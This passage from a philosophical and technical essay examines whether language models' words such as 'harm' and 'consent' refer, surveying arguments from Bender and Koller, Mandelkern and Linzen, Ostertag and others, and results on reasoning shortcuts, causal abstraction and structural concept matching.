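The descriptions don't settle everything, because some of them depend on moral judgements. A robber who says "Your money or your life" does not obtain consent, but a customer who threatens to shop elsewhere may well obtain the shopkeeper's consent to a lower price. One natural explanation is that the customer has a right to leave and the robber has no right to kill, but this uses a moral notion to decide which threats rule out consent. "Harm" can raise the same difficulty. A new bakery may ruin an old one by selling better bread, and people can disagree about whether that counts as harm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that, for the purposes of criminal law, only setbacks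 to someone's interests that are also wrongs count as harms. Under that definition, Utilitas and Kantopia would disagree about harm wherever they disagreed about which setbacks were wrongs.

Descriptive content also helps only if the descriptive words already have referents. People have seen broken legs and heard threats, but a model that has learned only relations among words would have to treat "leg", "threat" and "understand" as further terms in the network. The richer content of "consent" would then add structure to the network without connecting it to anything outside. If something else connected those ordinary words to their referents, that would also settle much of what "harm" and "consent" refer to. It would do less to settle what "wrong" refers to, because two communities could agree about every injury and threat and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

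## Arguments over whether language models' words refer

Philosophers and computational linguists disagree about whether a language model's ordinary words, such as "leg" and "threat", refer to legs and threats. Much of the recent argument responds to a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with the kind of message the other would have sent.

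The islander may not notice anything. But the octopus has never come across a coconut. If it had to choose between a coconut and a stone, it couldn't work out from the signals it remembers which one "coconut" refers to. More signals wouldn't help, because it has never come across the referents of the other words either.

Bender and Koller define form as whatever one can observe of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate. They argue that training text contains only form, so a learner never observes what the form relates to. Even if the octopus in their story had learned a complete and rigid network of signals, it would know that network only up to isomorphism.

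Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) note in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that this argument is mainly about what a system can learn. It doesn't directly address whether the words the system produces refer to anything. For example, the words in a letter still refer even if the courier who delivers it can't read the language.

### Meaning from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that words get their meaning from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there can't be any such machine. A treaty stays in force if somebody burns the paper copy, so the paper isn't what matters to the meaning of "treaty". Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts, much as people who don't know that water is H₂O have only part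 of the conceptual role of "water".

They also think text contains good clues to conceptual roles, because people's concepts shaped it. They compare working out these roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. The comparison applies less well to the octopus than it seems to, because astronomers know that their measurements are of the moon, while the octopus doesn't know what the text is about.

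The theory is most plausible for logical words. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for "true" and "false". But suppose we know the words "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false" only through the tables that show how they combine. If we swap "and" with "or" and "true" with "false", every line of the tables becomes another correct line, so the five words have an internal symmetry. For example, "true and false gives false" becomes "false or true gives true".

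Rules of inference remove this symmetry because they have a direction. We can infer A from "A and B" but not from "A or B". But the pattern of these rules still fits things other than logic, just as the value network's pattern fit the airport. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example of an AND-gate, an electronic component that produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. They conclude that a model's "and" expresses the logical concept only if it joins claims that can be true or false, and that following the rules doesn't guarantee this.

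Even if reference is optional, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, someone who tells a model to avoid harm needs the word "harm" to separate acts that cause harm from acts that don't. This is so even though "harm", like "justice", doesn't stand for a kind of physical object. A rule against harm would be useless if "harm" applied to nothing, whereas "perpetual motion machine" is useful even though it applies to nothing.

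Conceptual role can help a model a good deal in applying value terms to a situation already described in words. A model that reads "the patient stopped breathing after the dose" can infer that there was an injury, that injuries are harms, and that it should not recommend the dose. Matching words to a situation that nobody has described is harder. Suppose the octopus has learned from the telegraph that drowning people is a terrible harm, and can explain this to the islander at length. It might still hold a passing swimmer under water, because it can't tell that the signals for "drowning" refer to what it is doing.

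### Reference inherited from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen give a different answer, which doesn't depend on what information the model contains. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace it. In the other, a logic student named Luke texts it. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read the same claim in a one-sentence article.

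Luke's claim about Peano is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. But Luke has said something about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke has no experience of Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. The name he uses still refers to Peano because its history leads back through other speakers to Peano, as in Kripke's account of names. Philosophers call this approach *externalism* because it holds that facts outside a speaker's mind help to fix what words refer to.

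Putnam's example of elms and beeches shows how little speakers have to know for their words to refer. Many people know only that both are trees. In such a person's network of concepts, "elm" and "beech" could swap places without changing any relation, so the network has an internal symmetry. But if this person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, because their community, and especially its experts on trees, has settled which word refers to which tree.

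A model trained on text may be in the same position as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in its training text have histories of being used to refer, whereas in the octopus argument that text counts as bare form. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with other people only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally, they think most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

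If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's "harm" can refer to harm even if its network is full of symmetries. But the word's history would then be the anchor that fixes its reference, so their argument doesn't show that relations among concepts can fix it. They don't claim the argument is decisive. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, and they leave that question open.

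Kripke required borrowers of a name to *intend* to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from, which is one reason to doubt that language models' words refer. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to meet this requirement while assuming that models have no mental states. He separates learning a name from using it later. People usually use familiar names automatically, so he argues that later uses require only that the speaker not intend to change the reference, a condition that a system without intentions meets.

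Learning a name requires more, because something has to ensure that the learner will go on using it as others have. People do so because they intend to. Koch argues that a model does so because training adjusts it until it uses words as they occur in the text. Koch thinks the design of current models also rules out cases like the pet named Napoleon.

Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds of thing, such as "gold", "tiger", "money" and "point guard". He draws on Sally Haslanger's view that people can introduce a word by pointing to clear examples, and that the word then applies to everything of the same objective type, even if nobody can define that type. He does not discuss moral terms. "Harm" might fit the account if broken legs, burns and poisonings belong to one objective type, though it is less clear that this type settles whether a bakery harms its rival by selling better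 bread. "Wrong" is harder still to fit, because Utilitas and Kantopia start from different examples. If people's use of a word leaves its referent unsettled, a model that inherits the word can't inherit a settled referent.

### Why history might not be enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen published in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag (2025) objects to the view that a word's history by itself explains its reference. He argues that an explanation has to show why one thing is the case *rather than* another, which requires citing a difference between them. History can explain why "water" refers on Earth to H₂O rather than to the liquid on Twin Earth, because only H₂O played a part in the history of our word. But history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen and so the word's history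 leads back to both.

Ostertag considers whether experts could supply the missing difference, since ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without mentioning their beliefs or abilities. Chemists' usage also varies. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept water unsuitable for an experiment sensitive to isotopes, which are heavier or lighter atoms of the same element.

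The problem is at least as serious for value terms. People have often spoken of "harm" when there was an injury, a complaint and somebody to blame, so the word's history connects it to all three. The history of "consent" similarly connects that word to many signatures.

But this objection is more about how a community's words first get their referents than about how newcomers borrow them. Whatever the explanation, people do refer to H₂O and not to oxygen, so Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that a model only has to take over a word whose referent people have already settled. The model would still have to meet Kripke's requirement that borrowers have the right intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

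Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning, because words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning and models lack those intentions. To support the first claim, they describe a woman called Sita who mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's statement was false, so what she meant by "bat" must help determine what she said.

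This example shows that intentions settle some ambiguous cases, but not that every word needs an intention to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the general claim by arguing that any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language it belongs to. They accept that the necessary attitudes can be implicit, as they are in young children. Mandelkern and Linzen also allow that reference may require an implicit intention to follow the community's usage, but warn against asking more of models than of children.

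The second premise relies partly on claims about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector a model first assigns to the word, but not of the vectors it computes afterwards. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. The model therefore contains the information needed to tell the senses apart, although this doesn't establish that it intends anything.

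In another argument, which resembles Putnam's permutation, they imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same sentences as English but very different referents. If the statistics of text in the two languages were the same, a model trained on either would end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs. They use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words can refer because its outputs depend on whether its training text was intelligible, somewhat as a photocopy has meaning because the original did. The example shows that nothing inside the model determines whether its "harm" is a word of English or of English\*. But an externalist already accepts this, and would add that each model's words refer to whatever its own community's words refer to.

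According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, people who find a chatbot's answers informative are treating them as if a competent speaker had written them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain knowledge from it. On their view, someone might learn that a drug is harmful from a chatbot's warning, even though the warning itself has no meaning.

The reference that models inherit may also change as they contribute more to public language. *Technohybridism* (2026) discusses whether a community's practices change when model outputs feed back into them. If people copied a slightly different use of "harm" from chatbots, the word's public referent could shift, and later models would inherit the new one.

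### Structures that a system exploits

Other arguments concern the states inside a model instead of the words it produces. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that match patterns in the world, such as the similarities among colours. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match doesn't by itself show that the model represents colours, because, as Newman showed, structural matches are easy to find. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy without the frog's brain representing those asteroids.

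Iwan Williams draws on the widely accepted condition that the system must *exploit* the match. In rats, brain cells called place cells become active in particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The plan succeeds because the connections match the layout of the surroundings, so the cells are good candidates for representing places.

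The condition has two parts. *Causal sensitivity* requires the internal relations to affect what the system does. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. *Success relevance* requires the system to do better at its task when the match is closer. The frog fails this part because it catches no more flies if its brain activity matches the asteroids more closely.

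This condition excludes the drawer whose contents copied the structure of the value network, because no model gives better answers as a result of its value concepts matching a key, a stamp and a battery. It usually excludes the airport too. But if a program used the same network to decide when to cancel flights, the program might represent fog and strikes with it. What a structure represents then depends on what the system uses it for, which is something outside the structure.

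Iwan Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that gives some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. The experiment examined how models name capital cities. In certain layers, a model adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention often raised the correct city in the model's ranking without changing its answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

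Success relevance is harder to establish for a model whose inputs and outputs are all text. The model's internal pattern may match the real relation between countries and capitals, but it may also match the statistics of how people write about countries and cities. Because the statistics resemble the facts, a model that exploits only the statistics will incidentally match the facts too. To establish success relevance, we need to know which match explains the model's success, and the answer depends on what counts as success.

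Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, few people had heard the news, and a language model that hadn't been retrained still named Warsaw as the capital. The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write. Iwan Williams proposes identifying a system's task from the history that shaped its behaviour. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, but this behaviour persisted because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something else has failed.

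For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Training to predict the next word rewards probable words, whether or not what they say is true. Later training often uses human ratings of whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, which reward or penalize answers for what they mean. Iwan Williams concludes that models trained on such ratings can have tasks that involve representing the world accurately. A model trained only to predict words might also represent the world in order to predict better, but its task doesn't guarantee that it does.

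The two explanations make different predictions wherever the text and the world differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. An experimenter could push a model's internal pattern towards the real capitals or towards the common pairings, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023 by shifting the internal states that seemed to encode the locations of cities. When they moved the states away from the correct locations, the models became much worse at naming the country a city was in. But they didn't compare this with shifts away from the patterns in text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although these models had learned only to predict words.

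The relevant task for "harm" is less clear. If raters mark down an answer because it would hurt someone, then avoiding harm and avoiding what looks harmful to a rater are both part of the history that shaped the model. A harm that no rater could detect from reading an answer never affected a rating, so it is unclear from this history whether a model that overlooks such a harm has failed at its task.

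### Relations as traces of reference

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* combines the appeal to a community with an interest in what happens inside the model. It argues that a *referential profile*, rather than a single link between word and thing, connects people's word "Paris" to the city. This profile is the whole pattern of ways in which people describe Paris, recognise it, distinguish it from Paris in Texas, correct one another's mistakes about it and draw conclusions from what they hear. No single speaker uses the whole profile at once. People with quite different memories of Paris can still talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough and they accept corrections.

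A model has no memories of Paris, but according to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, training turns the traces that people's profiles leave in text into stable numerical relations, and the context determines which of these relations the model uses. A question about the Louvre draws on a different part of the profile of "Paris" than a question about capitals does. "Harm" also has a varied profile, because a doctor, a judge and a website moderator apply the word to different things and contrast it with different alternatives.

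*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's view that relations among words are not enough for reference. On their view, an internal state refers only if it has a suitable causal connection with the world and a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying information about the world. The paper adds that, in a language model, any such connection has to run through the relations that people's use of language has left in text.

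If writing about airports had produced exactly the same network as writing about harm and consent, the two networks would be traces of different subjects only because they came from different writing, just as identical bootprints can be traces of different people.

A sceptic can question how much the model's fluent use of a profile proves about reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that we can't look into other people's minds, so we judge what they refer to by how they use words, draw distinctions and respond to correction. But we also judge by what they do. If someone promises to fetch a coconut and comes back with a stone, we have evidence about what they mean by "coconut", and the octopus never gives the islander evidence of this kind. The account claims only that models refer in a limited and derivative way, not as people do.

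Traces can also be incomplete. Infants and animals suffer harms but don't write about them, and people who fear retaliation may keep quiet about theirs. A model could inherit the English word "harm", which covers these cases, but learn a profile of harm in which they hardly appear.

### The public word and the internal state

What a word refers to in a public language can differ from what a speaker's internal state represents. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches with "beech", even if nothing in their mind distinguishes the two. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, discuss what the word refers to, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything when it produces the word. Iwan Williams discusses what the model's internal state represents.

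Suppose the model that confuses consenting with signing a form writes "She consented" about a woman who signed under threat. If the model's words inherit their referents from English, the sentence is false. But the internal state that led to the sentence may have been accurate, because she did sign. The inherited referent makes the sentence a mistake, but it doesn't make the model less likely to repeat it.

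The public referent matters to anyone who relies on a model's output. If a model outputs "This plan will harm nobody," the ordinary meaning of "harm" determines whether the sentence is true. That meaning is also the standard for whether a model has followed an instruction, but an instruction gets its meaning from the person who gives it. When a doctor tells a model not to harm patients, the doctor's word refers to harm even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model's own outputs are meaningless.

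Whether the model then protects the patients depends on which features of a situation its internal states respond to and how those states affect its behavior. For someone who wants a model to avoid harm, these states therefore matter more than what the word "harm" refers to. Even if the model's word inherits its reference from human speakers, the internal state may respond to complaints, signatures or a rater's disapproval instead of harm. Testing this requires intervening on the model's internal states or examining cases in which harm occurs without its usual signs.

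## Mathematical results on what training can leave undetermined

A model can answer questions about harm correctly while the internal state that seems to stand for harm responds to something else. Two groups of theorems show how far correct answers can leave such states undetermined. The first is about networks that learn concepts only through the rules that connect them, and the second is about trying to read concepts out of a network after training.

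### Right answers from the wrong concepts

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network assigns concepts to an input, such as a photograph, and the rules derive an answer from those concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Labelling every pedestrian and red light in the training photographs would be expensive, so developers usually train such a system only on the final answers, in this case whether the car should stop.

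The rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Suppose a network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light. It still stops exactly when it should, and more photographs would not correct it. The mistake matters when the rules change, for example if the car might drive on in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the road. It would then wait at a red light on an empty street and drive on towards a pedestrian.

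Marconato and colleagues call it a *reasoning shortcut* when a system gives accurate answers that obey the rules but reaches them with wrongly assigned concepts. The sideways swap in the value network was a similar mistake, since it exchanged harm and refusal, which both count towards "forbidden".

### Adding digits

A standard test for neurosymbolic systems is adding handwritten digits. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set with only two sums. In one, the pictures show 4 and 5 and the answer is 9. In the other, they show 3 and 2 and the answer is 5. The network has to label each picture with a digit from 0 to 9, but the training set doesn't include the correct labels.

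It could label the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Both answers would be correct, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of labels add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so the two sums allow 60 labellings, only one of which is intended.

More sums would help. If two pictures of a 4 have the answer 8, the label for 4 must be 4, so the label for 5 must be 5, and only six labellings remain. If two pictures of a 3 have the answer 6, only the intended labelling remains. Sums can fix the labels because the answers are ordinary numbers and "plus" has its ordinary meaning. But no number of photographs with the answer "stop" can separate pedestrians from red lights, because the rule doesn't distinguish them.

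Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study a version in which the network must use each label exactly once. Four pictures show the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are also the labels. The rules require the labels for the pictures of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and the same for the pictures of 1 and 2.

The only pairs of digits that add up to 3 are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. The pictures of 0 and 3 can get either pair of labels, and the pictures of 1 and 2 get the other pair. The labels within each pair can be assigned in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings.

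| Labelling | picture of 0 | picture of 1 | picture of 2 | picture of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shortcut 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortcut 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortcut 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shortcut 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Takemura and colleagues trace such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the labels that keeps every acceptable labelling acceptable. For example, exchanging 1 and 2 is a symmetry that turns the intended labelling into shortcut 1. There are eight symmetries, including the one that moves nothing, and applying each to the intended labelling gives one row of the table.

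### Cycles, and shortcuts without symmetry

Swapping labels two at a time can reveal some shortcuts, but not all of them. Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules is free of shortcuts only if every such swap breaks a rule. If only one labelling satisfies the rules, swapping two of its labels gives a different labelling, which can't satisfy them.

However, passing the test is not enough. Their counterexample has three pictures and the labels 0, 1 and 2. The second label must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, where 0 comes after 2 as on a clock face. Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure. Suppose each picture shows one of the three, and we know only that the second beats the first and the third beats the second. The pictures could show rock, paper and scissors in that order, but also paper, scissors and rock, or scissors, rock and paper. Exchanging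 any two labels breaks a rule, because rock does not beat paper, but moving all three one step around the cycle does not.

Adding the one-way relation "refusal overrides benefit" removed every unwanted symmetry from the value network. Rock, paper, scissors has two unwanted symmetries even though all its relations are one-way, so one-way relations alone don't guarantee a rigid structure.

Removing the symmetries may not be enough either. If we add that the third picture does not show paper, two labellings remain, (rock, paper, scissors) and (paper, scissors, rock). One step around the cycle turns the first into the second, but it turns the second into the labelling we have just excluded. A step in the other direction turns the first into the excluded labelling. The rules therefore have no symmetry left, but they still allow a shortcut. The number of matchings equals the number of symmetries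 only when we match two complete structures, and these rules describe the pictures only in part. Takemura and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result, noting that there may still be more than one acceptable labelling without symmetries.

Linking all the concepts through rules is neither sufficient nor necessary to rule out shortcuts. In the table, no rule links the pictures of 0 and 3 with those of 1 and 2, but shortcuts also remain for rock, paper and scissors, which are all linked. Conversely, a task with five digits has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the labels for 0 and 1 but have no link with the rest. If labels may repeat, the pictures of 2, 3 and 4 could have the labels 3, 2 and 3, or 4, 1 and 2. If the network has to use each label once, only the intended labelling is left. Takemura and colleagues leave open which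 general conditions guarantee a unique labelling.

### How hard it is to rule out shortcuts

A second labelling that satisfies the rules is enough to show that a shortcut exists, and anyone can check it quickly. Showing that there is no shortcut requires excluding every alternative, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ one-to-one ways to match 21 outputs with 21 concepts. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves them efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

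The proof turns a logical formula into a labelling problem. Each variable in the formula gets two outputs and two labels, "true" and "false", which can be assigned to the outputs in either order. Each labelling therefore assigns a truth value to every variable. The rules accept the intended labelling, and they accept any other labelling only if it makes the formula true. The rules therefore have no shortcuts exactly when the formula has no solution, meaning no assignment that makes it true, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Since each shortcut corresponds to one solution, counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions, which makes it #P-complete. Finding the smallest set of labels, from a given list of candidates, that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

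These results concern the worst case. On eight benchmark tasks, a search for up to 10,000 alternative labellings took less than a second. Requiring one-to-one labels removed all shortcuts in two digit tasks, but two driving tasks still had at least 10,000. Takemura and colleagues represented the driving tasks by a few made-up cases, so a full training set might exclude some of those shortcuts.

### Remedies

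Marconato and colleagues review ten remedies. Some supply information that distinguishes the concepts the network confuses. Developers can label the concepts in some of the inputs (concept supervision), which assumes that people can recognise the concepts and that the developers can afford the labels. They can also give the network typical examples of each concept (prototypes), which assumes that new cases resemble the examples. Developers can also rewrite the rules (knowledge editing) or train the network on several tasks that share concepts (multi-task learning). Both of these remedies assume that some correct rule treats the concepts differently, as the emergency rule does with pedestrians and red lights.

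The remaining remedies favour some ways of assigning concepts over others:

- *Abductive weak supervision* applies the rules backwards. It finds concepts that would yield the right answer and trains the network on those closest to its current guesses, which assumes that the right concepts are close by.
- *Entropy maximisation* and *smoothing* discourage the network from relying on a few concepts or settling on them too confidently. They assume that wrong assignments tend to be lopsided or premature.
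- *Reconstruction* requires that one can rebuild the input from the concepts, and so assumes that wrong assignments lose information.
- *Contrastive learning* assumes that we know which inputs belong together, such as two versions of one photograph.
- *Architectural disentanglement* processes each object separately, which assumes that we can separate the objects. It can stop a network from using its labels for the left digit to describe the right one, a mistake that addition allows because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum.

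None of these remedies prevents a clean swap. If a network labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian, its labels are as varied as before, they contain as much information about the photograph, and two versions of one photograph still get the same label. Abductive weak supervision would even reinforce the swap, because the swapped concepts already yield the right answer. These remedies therefore help mainly against networks that merge concepts or mix up objects. To remove a symmetry, someone has to add a rule that breaks it or tie a concept to examples. Marconato and colleagues regard preventing shortcuts without expensive labels as an open problem.

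### Testing a guess about a network's concepts

Most language models don't come with a list of rules to check for symmetries, so researchers have to examine their internal states to find out which concepts the models use. *Causal abstraction* is a method for testing a guess about those states, written as an algorithm with named steps. For example, a medical program might first determine whether the patient consented, then permit an operation only if they did.

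To test this guess, researchers run the network on one case in which the patient refused and another in which the patient consented. They copy the part of the internal state that supposedly encodes consent from the consenting patient's case into the refusing patient's case, then let the network finish. The algorithm permits the operation when its consent step is changed in the same way, so the network passes the test if it also permits the operation. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

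The guess also has to specify which part of the state encodes consent. This part is often not a single neuron, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses the numbers in a layer as new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from one case to the other, reverse the map, and let the network continue. They train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

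Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this method becomes uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof rests on five assumptions. There must be no more possible inputs than counting numbers, which is true of texts. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer. Each layer must have, for every possible answer, some state that leads to it. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer. The network must also answer every input correctly.

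These assumptions are fairly weak. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly represent different inputs differently before training, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof constructs the map as a kind of lookup table. The states that inputs can produce in a layer can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many real numbers to list this way, so the map can give each state a different value in *every* coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire state, and with it the input, so we can use any one coordinate to work out whether the patient consented.

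Copying a coordinate from one case to another usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. When we reverse the map, we can choose which state such a combination stands for, so we pick one that leads the network to the answer the algorithm requires. There are enough suitable states for each combination to have its own. The network passes every test because we built the algorithm's answers into the map.

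### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found maps for networks that don't. In one experiment, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no if only one did. The algorithm checked each pair separately and then compared the results. With the most complex maps, an untrained network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50%.

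They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second. Complex maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested.

Sutter and colleagues fitted a map with one set of names and tested it with another. The map for the fully trained model still worked perfectly, but the map for the untrained model failed, so it had not uncovered a hidden ability. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new cases. In the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only stored the first item, even on a trained network. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1,280,000.

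### Why linear maps can fail

A linear map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old numbers. Sutter and colleagues use linear maps that only rotate or reflect the space of states. In a layer of 16 neurons, such a map's effect on 16 independent states determines its effect on all others, so it can't work as a lookup table. A rotation of this space has only 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable numbers, and it has to pass thousands of tests. If it passes, we learn something about the network, because it could easily have failed.

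Sutter and colleagues checked this with networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether A and B are both true or B and C are both true. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately, while the alternative computes B and "A or C". They trained one network to use each algorithm. With linear maps, each network's own algorithm fitted perfectly at the layer where they had trained the network to use it, while the alternative scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

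Linear comparisons can also distinguish algorithms across networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting the list and others by counting. On a scale where 1 means that linear comparison can't tell two groups of networks apart, sorting networks averaged 0.01 when compared with counting networks and 0.43 when compared with each other. The method can show that two networks share an algorithm without identifying it, much like knowing a structure up to isomorphism.

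But allowing only linear maps is hard to justify, because some networks seem to encode concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. More complex maps would find them, but allowing such maps would also allow the lookup table again. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network, which suggests that the map may have supplied part of the solution.

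### Symmetry, reinterpretation and simplicity

Reasoning shortcuts correspond to internal symmetries. In these shortcuts, the concepts swap roles while "plus", "or" and "stop" keep their meanings. Further rules can restore the concepts to their original roles.

The theorem about unrestricted maps is the counterpart of free reinterpretation. We keep the network and the algorithm fixed and change which parts of the network the algorithm's steps refer to until every test comes out right. A more detailed algorithm doesn't prevent this if the network has room for it, because we can construct a new map in the same way. The proof resembles Newman's, which also required only enough objects.

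This result is more surprising than Putnam's because the tests are causal. Lewis requires an actual causal connection, and interchange interventions meet that requirement because they change the network's state and, as a result, its answer. Yet if any collection of states can count as the part that encodes consent, some collection will have the required effects. Such a test therefore needs a limit on what can count as a cause. The theorem concerns how internal states affect answers, not how words are connected with things outside the network, so it does not refute causal theories of reference.

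A preference for simple maps supplies such a limit, much as natural properties do for Lewis. It is easier to defend in one respect, because networks compute largely with weighted sums, which is a reason to favour linear maps that doesn't depend on any view about the world's real divisions. But someone still has to decide how much simplicity to give up for a better fit, and Lewis's account faces a similar problem.

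Requiring a simple map between a network's coordinates and concepts doesn't remove reasoning shortcuts. If a network has one coordinate for "pedestrian" and another for "red light", swapping them is a reflection, which is a linear map. A simple map also doesn't connect the network with anything outside it. If the patients in every test case consented if and only if they signed a form, a coordinate that passed every test for consent would also pass every test for having signed.

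## Experiments that match concepts by structure alone

*Blind matching* pairs the items of two systems of concepts, such as one learned from text and one learned from photographs, by comparing the relations within each system, without any example pairs. Unlike tests of a network's internal states, it doesn't require a guess about what those states encode. If it pairs the word "dog" with photographs of dogs, the relations among words must contain enough information to identify those photographs.

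### Comparing two tables

Suppose a language model gives "bird" and "dog" a similarity of 0.6, "bird" and "aeroplane" 0.4, and "dog" and "aeroplane" 0.1. We also have three unlabelled groups of photographs. A vision model, which turns images into vectors, gives a similarity of 0.7 for groups 2 and 3, 0.5 for groups 1 and 3, and 0.2 for groups 1 and 2.

There are six ways to match the words with the groups. For each one, we square the difference between the similarity of two words and the similarity of their groups, then add up the results for all three pairs of words.

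| bird | dog | aeroplane | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| group 3 | group 2 | group 1 | 0.03 |
| group 3 | group 1 | group 2 | 0.11 |
| group 2 | group 3 | group 1 | 0.21 |
| group 1 | group 3 | group 2 | 0.41 |
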